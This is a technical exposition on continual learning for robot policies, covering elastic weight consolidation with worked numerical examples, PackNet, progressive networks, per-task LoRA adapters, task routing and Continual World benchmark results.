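A weight that strongly affects the gripper command during bowl stacking gets a high Fisher value. A weight feeding a unit that is never active during that task gets a value of zero, so training on the towel task can change it without penalty. Halving the standard deviation of the policy's action distribution quadruples every Fisher value, so EWC penalizes weight changes more heavily when the policy chooses its actions more precisely.

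### The loss, its strength and its storage

With these approximations, EWC minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}}(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

where the strength $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

If $L_B$ is the average loss per example, the derivation implies that $\lambda$ should equal $N_A/N_B$, which is 1 for tasks with equal amounts of data. In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$. Huszár notes that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to underestimate how uncertain the weights are, and that an adjustable strength gives better control. For robot data, it also isn't clear how many independent examples a task contains, because successive frames are so similar.

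EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, the anchor $\theta^*_{A,i}$ and the Fisher value $F_i$. For a policy with a million weights, these take up 8 megabytes, less than one of the demonstrations that Zhu and colleagues recorded on physical arms. For a pretrained policy with three billion weights, they would take up 24 gigabytes, about as much as 2,700 of those demonstrations. EWC therefore takes less space than replay only when the policy is fairly small. It keeps no camera images, so its privacy advantage doesn't depend on the policy's size.

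### An example with two weights

Suppose that training on task A ended at weights $(1,1)$, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The old task thus depends heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second. Let the loss on the new task be half the squared distance to $(0,3)$, and let the old loss be exactly the quadratic that EWC assumes:

$$L_A=\tfrac12\big[10(\theta_1-1)^2+0.1(\theta_2-1)^2\big],\qquad L_B=\tfrac12\big[\theta_1^2+(\theta_2-3)^2\big].$$

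Each weight settles at an average of its old value and the value that suits the new task, weighted by $\lambda F_i$ and 1 respectively. With $\lambda=1$, the first weight ends at $10/11\approx0.91$, which is 9% of the way to its new-task value, and the second ends at $3.1/1.1\approx2.82$, which is 91% of the way.

| Training on the new task | Final weights | Old loss | New loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
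| No protection | (0, 3) | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| Uniform penalty of 5 | (0.83, 1.33) | 0.14 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| EWC, $\lambda=0.1$ | (0.50, 2.98) | 1.45 | 0.13 | 1.57 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | (0.91, 2.82) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| EWC, $\lambda=10$ | (0.99, 2.00) | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The uniform penalty of 5 is close to the average of the two Fisher values. It protects the old task slightly better than EWC with $\lambda=1$, but the loss on the new task is four times as high, because the uniform penalty also restrains a weight that the old task barely uses.

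EWC with $\lambda=1$ minimizes the sum of the old and new losses, so it matches joint training on equally weighted tasks without using any old data. The match holds only because the old loss in this example is a quadratic with no interaction between the two weights.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each new task used the same images with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Without a penalty on weight changes, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A uniform penalty slowed this decline but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in sequence and stayed accurate on all three. In a longer sequence, errors grew only modestly, whereas earlier methods had given reasonable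 results on at most two such tasks.

The researchers also compared the Fisher values of pairs of tasks to see whether the tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffling affected only a small square in the middle of the image, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When it affected almost the whole image, the tasks relied on largely different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. EWC can therefore use separate weights where tasks differ, without anyone assigning weights to tasks in advance.

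In the other experiment, a reinforcement learning agent trained on ten Atari games in random order, returning to each several times. The score for each game was capped at 1, which meant human level, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

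Other features of this agent helped it alongside EWC. Every layer had separate biases and multiplicative gains for each game, which is a small amount of parameter isolation. The agent also kept a separate replay buffer for each game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the buffers as short-term memory for learning the current game and EWC as the means of retaining skills for longer, but an agent that returns to a game can also practise it again. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and the penalty for a game applied only after 20 million frames of play. The penalty strength was set to 400. The theoretical value of 1 is little guide here, because the loss in this kind of reinforcement learning is not the negative log-probability that the derivation assumes. The results are good evidence that EWC can work as part of a larger system, but weaker evidence that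 the penalty would work on its own in a robot that never revisits a task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher values by adding random noise to the weights of agents trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than the same amount spread evenly, so the values contained information about importance. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low values. They concluded that the method overstates the certainty that particular weights don't matter.

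### What the diagonal leaves out

The diagonal treats each weight as if its effect did not depend on the others. Suppose instead that the old task depends only on the difference between two weights. This could happen if two units always respond together, with one raising a motor command and the other lowering it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes in the two weights, the true increase in the old loss and the EWC penalty (with $\lambda=1$) are

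$$\Delta L_A=\tfrac{c}{2}(d_1-d_2)^2,\qquad \text{penalty}=\tfrac{c}{2}(d_1^2+d_2^2).$$

| Change in the two weights | True increase in old loss | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first rises by 1 | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |
| Both rise by 1 | 0 | $c$ |
| One rises by 1, the other falls by 1 | $2c$ | $c$ |

The penalty is accurate when only one weight moves. When both weights move together, it penalizes a harmless change, and when they move apart, it is half the true increase in loss.

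Suppose $c=10$ and the new task requires both weights to rise by 2. Training without the EWC penalty would make this change without any forgetting. Under EWC, each weight rises by only $2/11\approx0.18$, and the new task's loss falls from 4 to 3.3. A lower $\lambda$ would let the weights rise further, but it would also weaken the protection against moving them apart, which is already too weak, so no value of $\lambda$ can correct both errors.

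Storing the whole matrix is impractical, so *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates it with a matrix built from a single vector $v$, which gives the penalty $\tfrac12(v\cdot d)^2$. The vector has only as many numbers as the diagonal, and with $v=\sqrt{c}\,(1,-1)$ the penalty would reproduce the true loss in this example exactly. But a single vector can't describe a task that constrains many combinations of weights independently. According to the paper, diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps, yield a suitable vector without extra computation. Some robot policies also generate their actions by diffusion, so the idea may carry over to them.

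The diagonal approximation also weakens the theoretical guarantees against forgetting. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026) derives approximate upper bounds on the increase in the old loss. The bound for EWC grows with the number of weights divided by the smallest value on the Fisher diagonal, and includes a term for the difference between the diagonal and the full matrix. A large network has millions of weights, some with Fisher values close to zero, so the bound would be far too high to guarantee that a robot keeps a skill.

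### A local approximation

Even the full matrix would describe the old loss only near $\theta^*_A$. In the two-weight example, the second weight moved by 1.82 because its Fisher value was only 0.1, and the quadratic estimated that this move would raise the old loss by 0.17. If the true loss at a distance $d$ from this weight's old value were $0.05d^2+0.05d^4$, the curvature at the old solution would be the same and EWC would make the same move, but the old loss would rise by 0.71. For a move of 0.5, the estimated and true increases would be close, at 0.013 and 0.016.

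This error is hard to avoid because EWC allows the largest changes in the weights that looked unimportant at the old solution. It may also help explain why noise in supposedly irrelevant weights harmed the Atari agents.

The approximation gets worse over a long sequence of tasks. De Haan and colleagues point out that the curvature of the old tasks' losses changes as later tasks move the weights, while the stored estimate stays fixed. A robot without the old data cannot measure the curvature again. Replay avoids this problem because it computes the old tasks' gradient at the current weights whenever it samples the buffer.

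The derivation also assumes that training on task A reached a minimum. If training stopped earlier, the gradient of task A's loss is not zero at the anchor, and the penalty omits the resulting linear term.

### Penalties over many tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to their values after both earlier tasks, with one penalty anchored at each. Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice. The weights at the end of task B were already a compromise between A and B, so an anchor there includes A's influence, and a separate anchor for A adds it again. Applying the Laplace approximation at each step gives a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together:

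$$L(\theta)=L_k(\theta)+\frac12\sum_i\Big(\sum_{t<k}\lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{k-1,i})^2 .$$

To see the difference, suppose a model has one weight, tasks A, B and C are best solved at 0, 3 and 6, all three losses have a curvature of 1, and every $\lambda$ is 1. Joint training would settle at the average, 3. With sequential training, the weight is at 0 after A and 1.5 after B. Huszár's single penalty has a stiffness of 2 and is anchored at 1.5, so training on C ends at $(6+2\times1.5)/3=3$, as joint training would. With separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1.5, training on C ends at $(6+0+1.5)/3=2.5$, which is too close to the solution for task A.

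In a published reply, EWC's inventors accepted that the two forms differ from the third task onwards but defended their own as empirically valid. Huszár had also acknowledged that the bias may never appear in experiments, because tuning can give later tasks a larger $\lambda$. The single penalty has since become common, partly because it needs only one anchor and one running total per weight. A list of separate penalties for 50 tasks would need fifty of each. (Separate penalties could also be merged into one, since two quadratics add up to a quadratic, but the combined anchor in this example would be at 0.75 and the bias would remain.)

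With either form, the total stiffness keeps growing. If every task has a curvature of 1, as in the example, the weight moves halfway to its target on the second task, a tenth of the way on the tenth and a fiftieth of the way on the fiftieth. Weighting all tasks equally requires exactly these shrinking steps, which replay with a fixed replay frequency does not provide. But the sum also includes every mistaken estimate, such as when the diagonal penalises harmless changes. The second weight in the two-weight example moved 91% of the way to its target when its Fisher value was 0.1. If fifty tasks each add 0.1, it moves only 17% of the way, and the policy may then forget little only because it can barely learn.

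Online EWC multiplies the running total by a decay factor after each task. With a factor of 0.9 and a Fisher value of 1 per task, the total never exceeds 10, so the weight can always move at least an eleventh of the way. However, protection for any one task falls to 12% of its original strength after 20 more tasks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) compared EWC with online EWC on a sequence of image classes, learned as an initial 50 and then ten groups of five. Final accuracy was 11.5% with EWC and 26.4% with online EWC. The network had to choose among all the classes without being given the group an image came from, a setting in which EWC is known to do poorly. Robot policies are usually given the identity of the task they are performing.

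### Computing the Fisher information

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain in detail how to compute the Fisher information, and researchers have since computed it in several ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of them on ten image classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. Each task had its own output layer, and van de Ven tuned $\lambda$ for every method.

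| Squared gradients that the method averages | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: every class, weighted by its predicted probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, but on only 500 images per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled: one class per image, drawn from the predictions | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical: the correct class only | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched: the correct class, with gradients combined before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
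| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer images if time is short. The differences between the methods are small, with standard errors of about 0.7 points, and all five are far better than no protection. The choice of method matters more for setting $\lambda$. On an easier task with handwritten digits, all five reached about 99%, but the batched method needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, because gradients from different examples partly cancel when they are averaged before squaring. For example, two gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ have an average square of 1, but the square of their average is 0. Popular software libraries use the batched method, so a researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used another method could end up with almost no protection and conclude that EWC doesn't work.

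*Fishers for Free?* (2025) suggests that even a rough estimate of the Fisher information can be good enough. Common training algorithms already keep a running average of squared gradients for each weight. Using this average in place of the Fisher information gave slightly better results in three image-classification experiments, though it also changed the strength of the penalty.

The empirical version underweights examples the network has learned well. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the exact value for that output is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, while the empirical value is $0.01^2=0.0001$, about a hundred times smaller. In the bell-curve policy, the empirical version replaces one factor of $\sigma^2$ with the squared error on the recorded action. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the policy is off by 0.01, the empirical value is again a hundredth of the exact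 one.

A larger $\lambda$ can't compensate for this effect, because it varies between examples. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that the empirical version weights each example by the squared size of its loss gradient with respect to the network's output. Examples with large errors, including corrupted ones, therefore dominate the estimate. In robot learning, a demonstration in which the person's hand slipped could outweigh many clean ones, and a movement that the policy has mastered could get little protection. Wiest divides out this factor so that all examples count about equally, which raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2.0 percentage points over EWC.

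Liu and Chang use a different remedy for classifiers, reversing the sign of the network's raw outputs while computing importance so that confident correct predictions produce large gradients instead of tiny ones. In their experiment with ten groups of classes, this raised final accuracy from 11.5% to 44.9%. In a pretrained model that learned four vision-and-language tasks, accuracy on the second task fell from 73% to 67% by the end, compared with 73% to 52% under ordinary EWC. The first comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because it used one of the libraries that van de Ven identifies as using the batched method, so the baseline probably depended heavily on how well its $\lambda$ was tuned. None of these corrections was tested on a robot.

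### Related penalties

Several other methods keep the quadratic penalty but measure importance differently. The simplest, usually called L2, gives every weight the same importance, like the uniform penalty in the two-weight example.

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how much the overall size of the network's output changes when a weight changes. It works without labels, but Liu and Chang found that it can also protect weights that barely affect a classifier's predictions.

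Variational continual learning (VCL) also starts from Bayes' rule, but it learns a probability distribution over the weights during training, whereas EWC fits a Gaussian around the final weights afterwards. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* shows that a modified form of VCL includes online EWC as a limiting case.

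## Parameter isolation: PackNet, progressive networks and adapters

Under EWC, a weight that matters for bowl stacking can still change if the towel task's gradient on it is large enough. Parameter isolation prevents this by freezing the weight. PackNet finds weights for the next task within a fixed-size network, while progressive networks and adapters add new weights.

### PackNet step by step

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) builds on the finding from network compression research that a trained network can often lose more than half its weights with little harm. It uses the spare weights for later tasks. For a robot that learns to stack bowls and then to fold towels, the method works as follows.

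1. Train the whole network on bowl stacking.
2. In each layer, sort the weights by absolute size and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
3. Retrain the surviving weights on bowl stacking, because the sudden loss of connections makes the policy worse.
4. Freeze the survivors and record which weights they are in a *mask*.
5. Train the zeroed weights on towel folding. The frozen bowl weights take part in every calculation but don't change.
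6. Prune the towel weights in the same way, retrain and freeze the survivors, and start the next task with whatever is left.

Retraining takes about half as many passes through the data as the original training, so each task takes about 1.5 times as much training as ordinary fine-tuning. Every step uses only the current task's data.

Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate the procedure with a filter of 25 weights. After training on the first task, pruning keeps 10 weights and frees 15. The second task trains those 15, and pruning then keeps 10 of them and frees five for the third task. The first task therefore uses 10 weights, the second uses 20 and the third uses all 25.

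### Why the old tasks stay exactly the same

Let $o_i$ be the number of the task that owns weight $i$. To perform task $k$, the robot uses the weights

$$\theta^{(k)}_i=\begin{cases}\theta_i & \text{if } o_i\le k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training on later tasks changes only weights with $o_i>k$, and task $k$'s mask sets all of those to zero, so its policy remains the same function after any number of later tasks. The old task's loss doesn't depend on the weights still being trained, so the dot product between its gradient and any new step is exactly zero. Unlike EWC, which relies on a quadratic approximation near the old solution, PackNet protects the old task however far the new weights move.

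PackNet needs a mask as well as frozen weights, because weights trained for later tasks can still change the output on an earlier one. Suppose the gripper command is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, where a positive value closes the gripper. Training on bowls ends at $(\theta_1,\theta_2)=(2,\,0.1)$, pruning removes $\theta_2$, and retraining moves $\theta_1$ to 2.1. Towel training then sets $\theta_2$ to $-3$. When both inputs are 1, the bowl mask excludes $\theta_2$, so the command is 2.1 and the gripper closes. Without the mask, the command would be $-0.9$ and the robot would drop the bowl, even though towel training left $\theta_1$ unchanged. EWC has no mask, so a weight that looked unimportant for an old task still affects the command when the robot returns to that task.

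A new task uses all the old weights but can't change them. Towel folding can reuse whatever the bowl weights compute about edges, distances or reaching, but it can't leave any of them out, because the mask for task $k$ includes every weight that belongs to an earlier task. If an old weight is unhelpful, the new weights have to compensate for it.

The mask covers only the connections between units, but a layer's output also depends on each unit's bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs. Many networks also normalise a unit's output by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, both estimated during training. If a unit outputs 3 and the stored mean and standard deviation are 2 and 1, the normalised value is 1. If training on towels moved the mean and standard deviation to 4 and 2, the same output would become $-0.5$, and the bowl policy would change even though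 all its weights were intact.

Mallya and Lazebnik therefore freeze the biases and normalisation statistics after the first round of pruning. Keeping a separate copy for each task would also protect the old tasks. In their experiments, separate biases made almost no difference. Separate normalisation parameters improved accuracy, but Mallya and Lazebnik kept them shared across tasks to save storage and keep the method simple.

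### How quickly the free weights run out

If each round prunes a fraction $p$ of the weights it has just trained, training on task $k$ updates $p^{\,k-1}$ of the network's weights, and pruning then leaves $p^{\,k}$ free. The table compares pruning 75% each time with dividing the network equally among ten tasks.

| Task | 75% pruning: trains on | Keeps | Left free | Equal division: trains on | Keeps | Left free |
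|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 75% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 18.8% | 56.3% | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 31.6% | 7.9% | 23.7% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

With 75% pruning, the free weights never quite run out, but task 20 would train only 0.4% of the network. A late task can set few weights but still computes with most of the network. Task 10, for example, runs on 94% of the weights.

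How much this matters depends on how well the old weights suit the new task. Mallya and Lazebnik tested extreme pruning on a network that had learned general image recognition from 1.3 million varied images and had half its weights free. Keeping only a tenth of the free weights for a new task, or 5% of the network, raised the error in recognising car models from 15.75% to 17.84%. If a robot policy starts from scratch and learns bowl stacking first, its old weights would probably be less useful for its tenth task.

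To divide the weights equally among $K$ tasks, the program prunes a share $(K-k)/(K-k+1)$ of the newly trained weights after task $k$. With ten tasks, this is 90% after the first, 50% after the ninth and nothing after the last. The last task then keeps five times as many weights as under 75% pruning. However, someone has to choose $K$ before the first pruning. If $K$ is ten, no free weights remain for an eleventh task. If $K$ is fifty, each task gets 2% of the weights, and most of the network goes unused if the robot learns only ten tasks.

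The masks take up little space. Since each task uses all the weights of the tasks before it, the program only needs to record, for each weight, which task it was assigned to. This takes $\log_2 N$ bits per weight for $N$ tasks, rounded up. Four tasks need two bits, a sixteenth of the 32 bits usually used to store the weight itself. Fifty tasks need six bits, or 0.75 megabytes for a policy with a million weights, compared with 8 megabytes for EWC's anchors and Fisher values.

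In the original PackNet experiments, Mallya and Lazebnik took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added three tasks: recognising bird species, car models and flower types. The combined network took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. With 75% pruning throughout, its error on cars was 15.75%, compared with 13.97% for a separate network and 56.42% for a new output layer trained on unchanged ImageNet features.

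Pruning raised PackNet's error on ImageNet, the first task, from 28.42% to 30.87%, and the error stayed there while the network learned the other tasks. The forgetting score would be zero if measured from the pruned and retrained network, but 2.45 points if measured from the network before pruning. The point at which an experimenter records $R_{j,j}$ therefore matters more for PackNet than for replay or EWC.

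### Progressive networks

A year before PackNet, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, had avoided the shortage of weights by adding a new network, or *column*, for every task. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and of the corresponding layer in every older column:

$$h_{k,i}=f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}U_{jk,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\;+\;W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1}\Big).$$

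Here $h_{k,i}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W_{k,i}$ contains the column's own weights, $U_{jk,i}$ contains the lateral connections from column $j$, and $f$ is the layer's nonlinear function. Training on task $k$ changes only $W_{k,i}$ and $U_{jk,i}$. The lateral connections run only from old columns to new ones, so column $k$ cannot affect older tasks and no mask is necessary.

Progressive networks remove two of PackNet's restrictions by giving every task a full network of new weights. The tenth task has as much capacity as the first, and training can exclude an unhelpful old column by setting the lateral weights from it to zero.

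Rusu and colleagues measured how much the old columns helped in reinforcement learning by comparing the average score during training with that of a single network that learned only the new game. On altered versions of Pong, a two-column network averaged 209% of this baseline, against 181% for ordinary fine-tuning of a network trained on another version. On pairs of different Atari games, the two methods scored about the same, at 132% and 133%. A control network whose first column had random frozen weights scored 134% on Pong and 96% on Atari. So some of the gain on Pong came from the larger network, but most came from what the first column had learned.

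Progressive networks grow quickly as tasks are added. With full lateral connections, $k$ columns need $k(k-1)/2$ sets of connections, or 45 for ten tasks and 190 for twenty. If each set is about as large as a column, the network is 55 times the size of the first column after ten tasks and 210 times after twenty. To limit this growth, Rusu and colleagues passed the old columns' outputs through small compressing layers. They also found that new columns used only a fraction of their capacity, and that this fraction shrank as columns were added, so later columns could probably be smaller. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes a progressive network built from low-rank parts. Over a sequence of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, its storage and trainable weights per task stayed close to those of a single policy, while the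 original design grew rapidly.

### A mask for each task over a fixed network

Isolation can also work without training any of the network's weights. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022) start with random weights and never change them. For each task, they learn a score for every weight, switch on the weights with positive scores and switch off the rest. Two tasks can use the same weight without conflict, so the network can't run out of free weights.

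However, these masks don't build on one another as PackNet's do, so each new task adds a full bit per weight. After 50 tasks, each weight needs 50 bits instead of PackNet's six. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also suggest that robots with continuous actions may need masks with continuous values, which can each take up as much space as the network itself. They start each new mask from a weighted combination of the old masks and a fresh one, so that old tasks can help new ones. With this addition, their agents solved tasks whose rewards were too rare for them to learn from scratch.

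### One adapter per task

Large pretrained policies make growth cheaper, because a new task may need only a small correction to what the policy already does. An *adapter* is a small trainable module that supplies the correction while the pretrained weights stay frozen. The most common kind in robot learning is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). For a layer with a weight matrix $W$ of size $d\times m$, it uses

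$$W'=W+\alpha\,BA,$$

where $B$ is $d\times r$, $A$ is $r\times m$, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and the rank $r$ is small. Only $A$ and $B$ train. They contain $r(d+m)$ numbers instead of $dm$, so for a 1,000 by 1,000 layer and a rank of 16 the module has 32,000 weights and the layer a million. In return, the correction can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

*TAIL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied adapters to continual learning from demonstrations. The method trains a separate adapter for each new task, stores it, and reloads it whenever the robot performs that task. In the main tests, one adapter served a group of eight related tasks. Each LoRA adapter took up 7.8 MB and the whole model about 660 MB, so about 84 adapters need as much space as one extra copy of the model. Performance on old tasks did not drop when the right adapter was loaded. LoRA also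 outperformed the three other kinds of adapter tested.

LoRA does not by itself isolate one task's parameters from another's. If the robot trains one module on bowls and then trains the same module on towels, the pretrained weights stay intact, but the towel training changes $A$ and $B$, which held the bowl skill. The dot-product argument applies to $A$ and $B$ as it does to any other shared weights. Freezing $W$ protects only what the policy could do before it trained on bowls, and only when the robot switches the module off.

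Merging each finished module into the pretrained weights before starting a new one has a similar effect. After $n$ tasks the policy has the weights $W+\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_n$, but the first module learned to work with $W+\Delta_1$. In *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained this way forgot nearly as much as one that had retrained all its weights. *Simple Recipe Works* found that a shared module can still forget little under other kinds of training, in its case on-policy reinforcement learning, but this is not due to isolation.

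### What isolation gives up

Every method in this family prevents later training from changing an old skill, so later training can't improve that skill either. A robot may learn a gentler grip from folding towels, but its policy for handling bowls will keep the old grip. Measured backward transfer can therefore rise above zero only by chance in testing.

Old tasks are easier to update with new data when each has its own adapter. If someone records better bowl demonstrations a year later, the robot can retrain the bowl adapter alone. A robot with PackNet can't retrain the bowl weights without also changing towel folding and every later task, which use the same weights. It would have to learn bowl stacking again as a new task, using up more of the free weights. Progressive networks have the same problem when later columns take input from the old one.

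A poor early solution does the most damage in PackNet, because weights fitted to clumsy first demonstrations stay in every later policy. Adapters depend similarly on the pretrained policy. Liu and colleagues found that TAIL performed worse when they first fine-tuned the pretrained image and language encoders on robot data, probably because the narrow data damaged the general features. Römer and colleagues insert their adapters mainly where the policy processes sensory input, and they note that these adapters rely on pretraining that covered varied movements.

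The error on each task also depends on the order in which the network learns them. In the image experiments, the error on cars was 16.00% when the network learned that task first after ImageNet, 18.34% when it was second and 19.91% when it was third. Averaged across the three added tasks, the error was about three percentage points higher when a task was learned third rather than first. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend starting with the hardest or least related task, but the owner of a household robot is unlikely to ask for tasks in that order.

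Separate adapters on a frozen policy can avoid this, since each can start from the same point, but then they share only the pretrained policy. TAIL starts each adapter from the previous one plus a little noise, which passes on some experience but makes task order matter again. Lei, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* that isolated adapters transfer too little to new tasks. Their method lets a new task use a weighted mixture of all the old adapters.

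Model growth is easier to control. Römer and colleagues add an adapter to a layer only if the new task's data look unfamiliar at that layer, and otherwise reuse an old one. In one simulated experiment with ten tasks, a stricter threshold cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16. The policy learned new tasks slightly less well but still forgot almost nothing.

### Choosing the right weights at run time

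The exact guarantee holds only if the robot knows which task it is performing. Rusu and colleagues list this as a limitation of progressive networks, and Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues assume an "oracle" that identifies the task. PackNet can't avoid needing to know the task by running all its tasks at once, because each task's mask changes what every layer computes. Mallya and Lazebnik tried removing whole filters instead of single weights, which would let the tasks run together. They could remove only about 30% of the filters before accuracy on the first task suffered badly, and the network had room for just one more task.

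Many robots receive a written or spoken instruction, and the simplest solution is to look up the task from it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, keep a table that links each instruction to a LoRA module. When the task changes, the program restores a clean copy of the pretrained weights, loads the module from disk and adds it in. This takes less than 100 milliseconds, and the policy then runs as fast as before. A module for their smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, takes up about 26 MB. (The researchers first train the shared policy on all the initial tasks together, so only tasks that arrive later test whether it can learn in sequence.)

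A fixed table that maps instructions to modules isn't learned, so it isn't subject to forgetting. But it works only if the instruction matches an entry, and people rarely phrase a request the same way every time. It also has no entry for a request that combines two skills, unless someone has trained a module for the combination.

Römer and colleagues choose adapters by what the policy senses, including the instruction. For each task, they train small networks called autoencoders to compress the features inside the policy and reconstruct them. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar features better than unfamiliar ones, so at each layer the program picks the task

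$$j^*=\arg\min_j\ \lVert x-D^j(x)\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the current feature vector and $D^j(x)$ is its reconstruction by the autoencoder for task $j$. Each autoencoder trains only on its own task's data and then stays fixed, so later tasks can't overwrite it. In their experiments, the adapters and autoencoders together increased the policy's size by about 2% per task.

The researchers tested this on a physical arm by changing the instruction three seconds into a movement, from putting a Lego block in a drawer to closing the drawer. The two tasks had almost identical scenes. In all ten attempts, the program switched adapters immediately, and the arm stopped approaching the block and went to the drawer.

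A learned router is more flexible, but it can forget. Lei and colleagues train a small network to mix the adapters based on the images, the instruction and the robot's state. This network learns the tasks in sequence, as an unprotected policy does, so they protect it with replay. They store some of the router's old inputs and outputs and keep training on them. These are short lists of numbers, so they take up much less space than demonstrations. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* describes a related compromise, in which a gate combines a short-term and a long-term LoRA module without a task label. This method also uses replay, because it doesn't strictly isolate the tasks.

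A robot cannot always identify its task from camera images. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a physical robot that faced the same four objects in the same arrangement for six different tasks, so it could identify the task only from the instruction. One policy ignored the instruction, made the same movement every time and never succeeded. A version trained to make better use of language succeeded in 50% of attempts with the original instructions and 40% with new wordings. Neither policy chose between masks or adapters, but a router that used only the images to do so would also have been unable to distinguish the six tasks.

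If the program picks the wrong mask, the old skill can fail completely. In the gripper example, the bowl mask gives a command of 2.1 and the towel mask gives $-0.9$, so a robot that stacks bowls with the towel mask opens its gripper when it should close it. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time with the right mask and never with the wrong one. If the program picks the right mask 90% of the time, success falls to 72%, and an experimenter who sees only the success rate would mistake the eight-point drop for forgetting.

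Römer and colleagues tested PackNet on simulated tasks without identifying the current task to the policy, and its negative backward transfer was between 41 and 67 points. Correctly masked weights can't produce a drop like that. The researchers don't say how masks were selected, but the most likely cause is that the policy used the wrong masks or none. If so, loading the right mask would restore the old skills without retraining.

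## Simulated reinforcement learning from scratch: the Continual World experiments

In Continual World, the experimenters tell the program which task comes next, so it always selects the correct output layer and, under PackNet, the correct mask. When Wołczyk and colleagues compared seven continual-learning methods there in 2021, PackNet came first and EWC second. Replay came close to last, although it stored all of the robot's past experience.

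### Ten tasks, practised twice

The benchmark uses ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The ten include hammering, closing a tap, pulling an object with a stick and placing an object on a shelf. The robot practises each task for one million steps, or 5,000 attempts of 200 steps each, before moving on. The main sequence, CW20, goes through the ten tasks twice in a fixed order. A shorter sequence, CW10, stops after the first round.

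At every step, the policy receives 12 numbers that give the 3D positions of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. It outputs four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for opening or closing it. The robot earns rewards for partial progress during practice, but success in testing means completing the task. Objects start each attempt in random positions.

The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given state, and training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns by moving its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for a stored step towards

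$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the current actor would take there, and $\gamma=0.99$ gives slightly less weight to later rewards. (The full algorithm also rewards varied behaviour and uses the lower of two critics' estimates.) The target therefore depends on the critic's own estimates and on the current actor, so an error in the critic can feed back into its training. Once training is over, the robot needs only the actor.

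Each network has four layers of 256 units, or about 200,000 weights, plus a separate output layer for each task. When the task changes, the program normally empties the buffer, and the robot takes 10,000 random actions to collect its first data. Wołczyk and colleagues typically ran each method 20 times with different random seeds.

### PackNet, EWC and the rest in 2021

The table gives results on CW20. Adding forgetting to final success shows how well each method learned the tasks in the first place.

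| Method | Success just after learning | Forgetting | Final success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Uniform penalty (L2) | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Replay (Perfect Memory) | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.34 |
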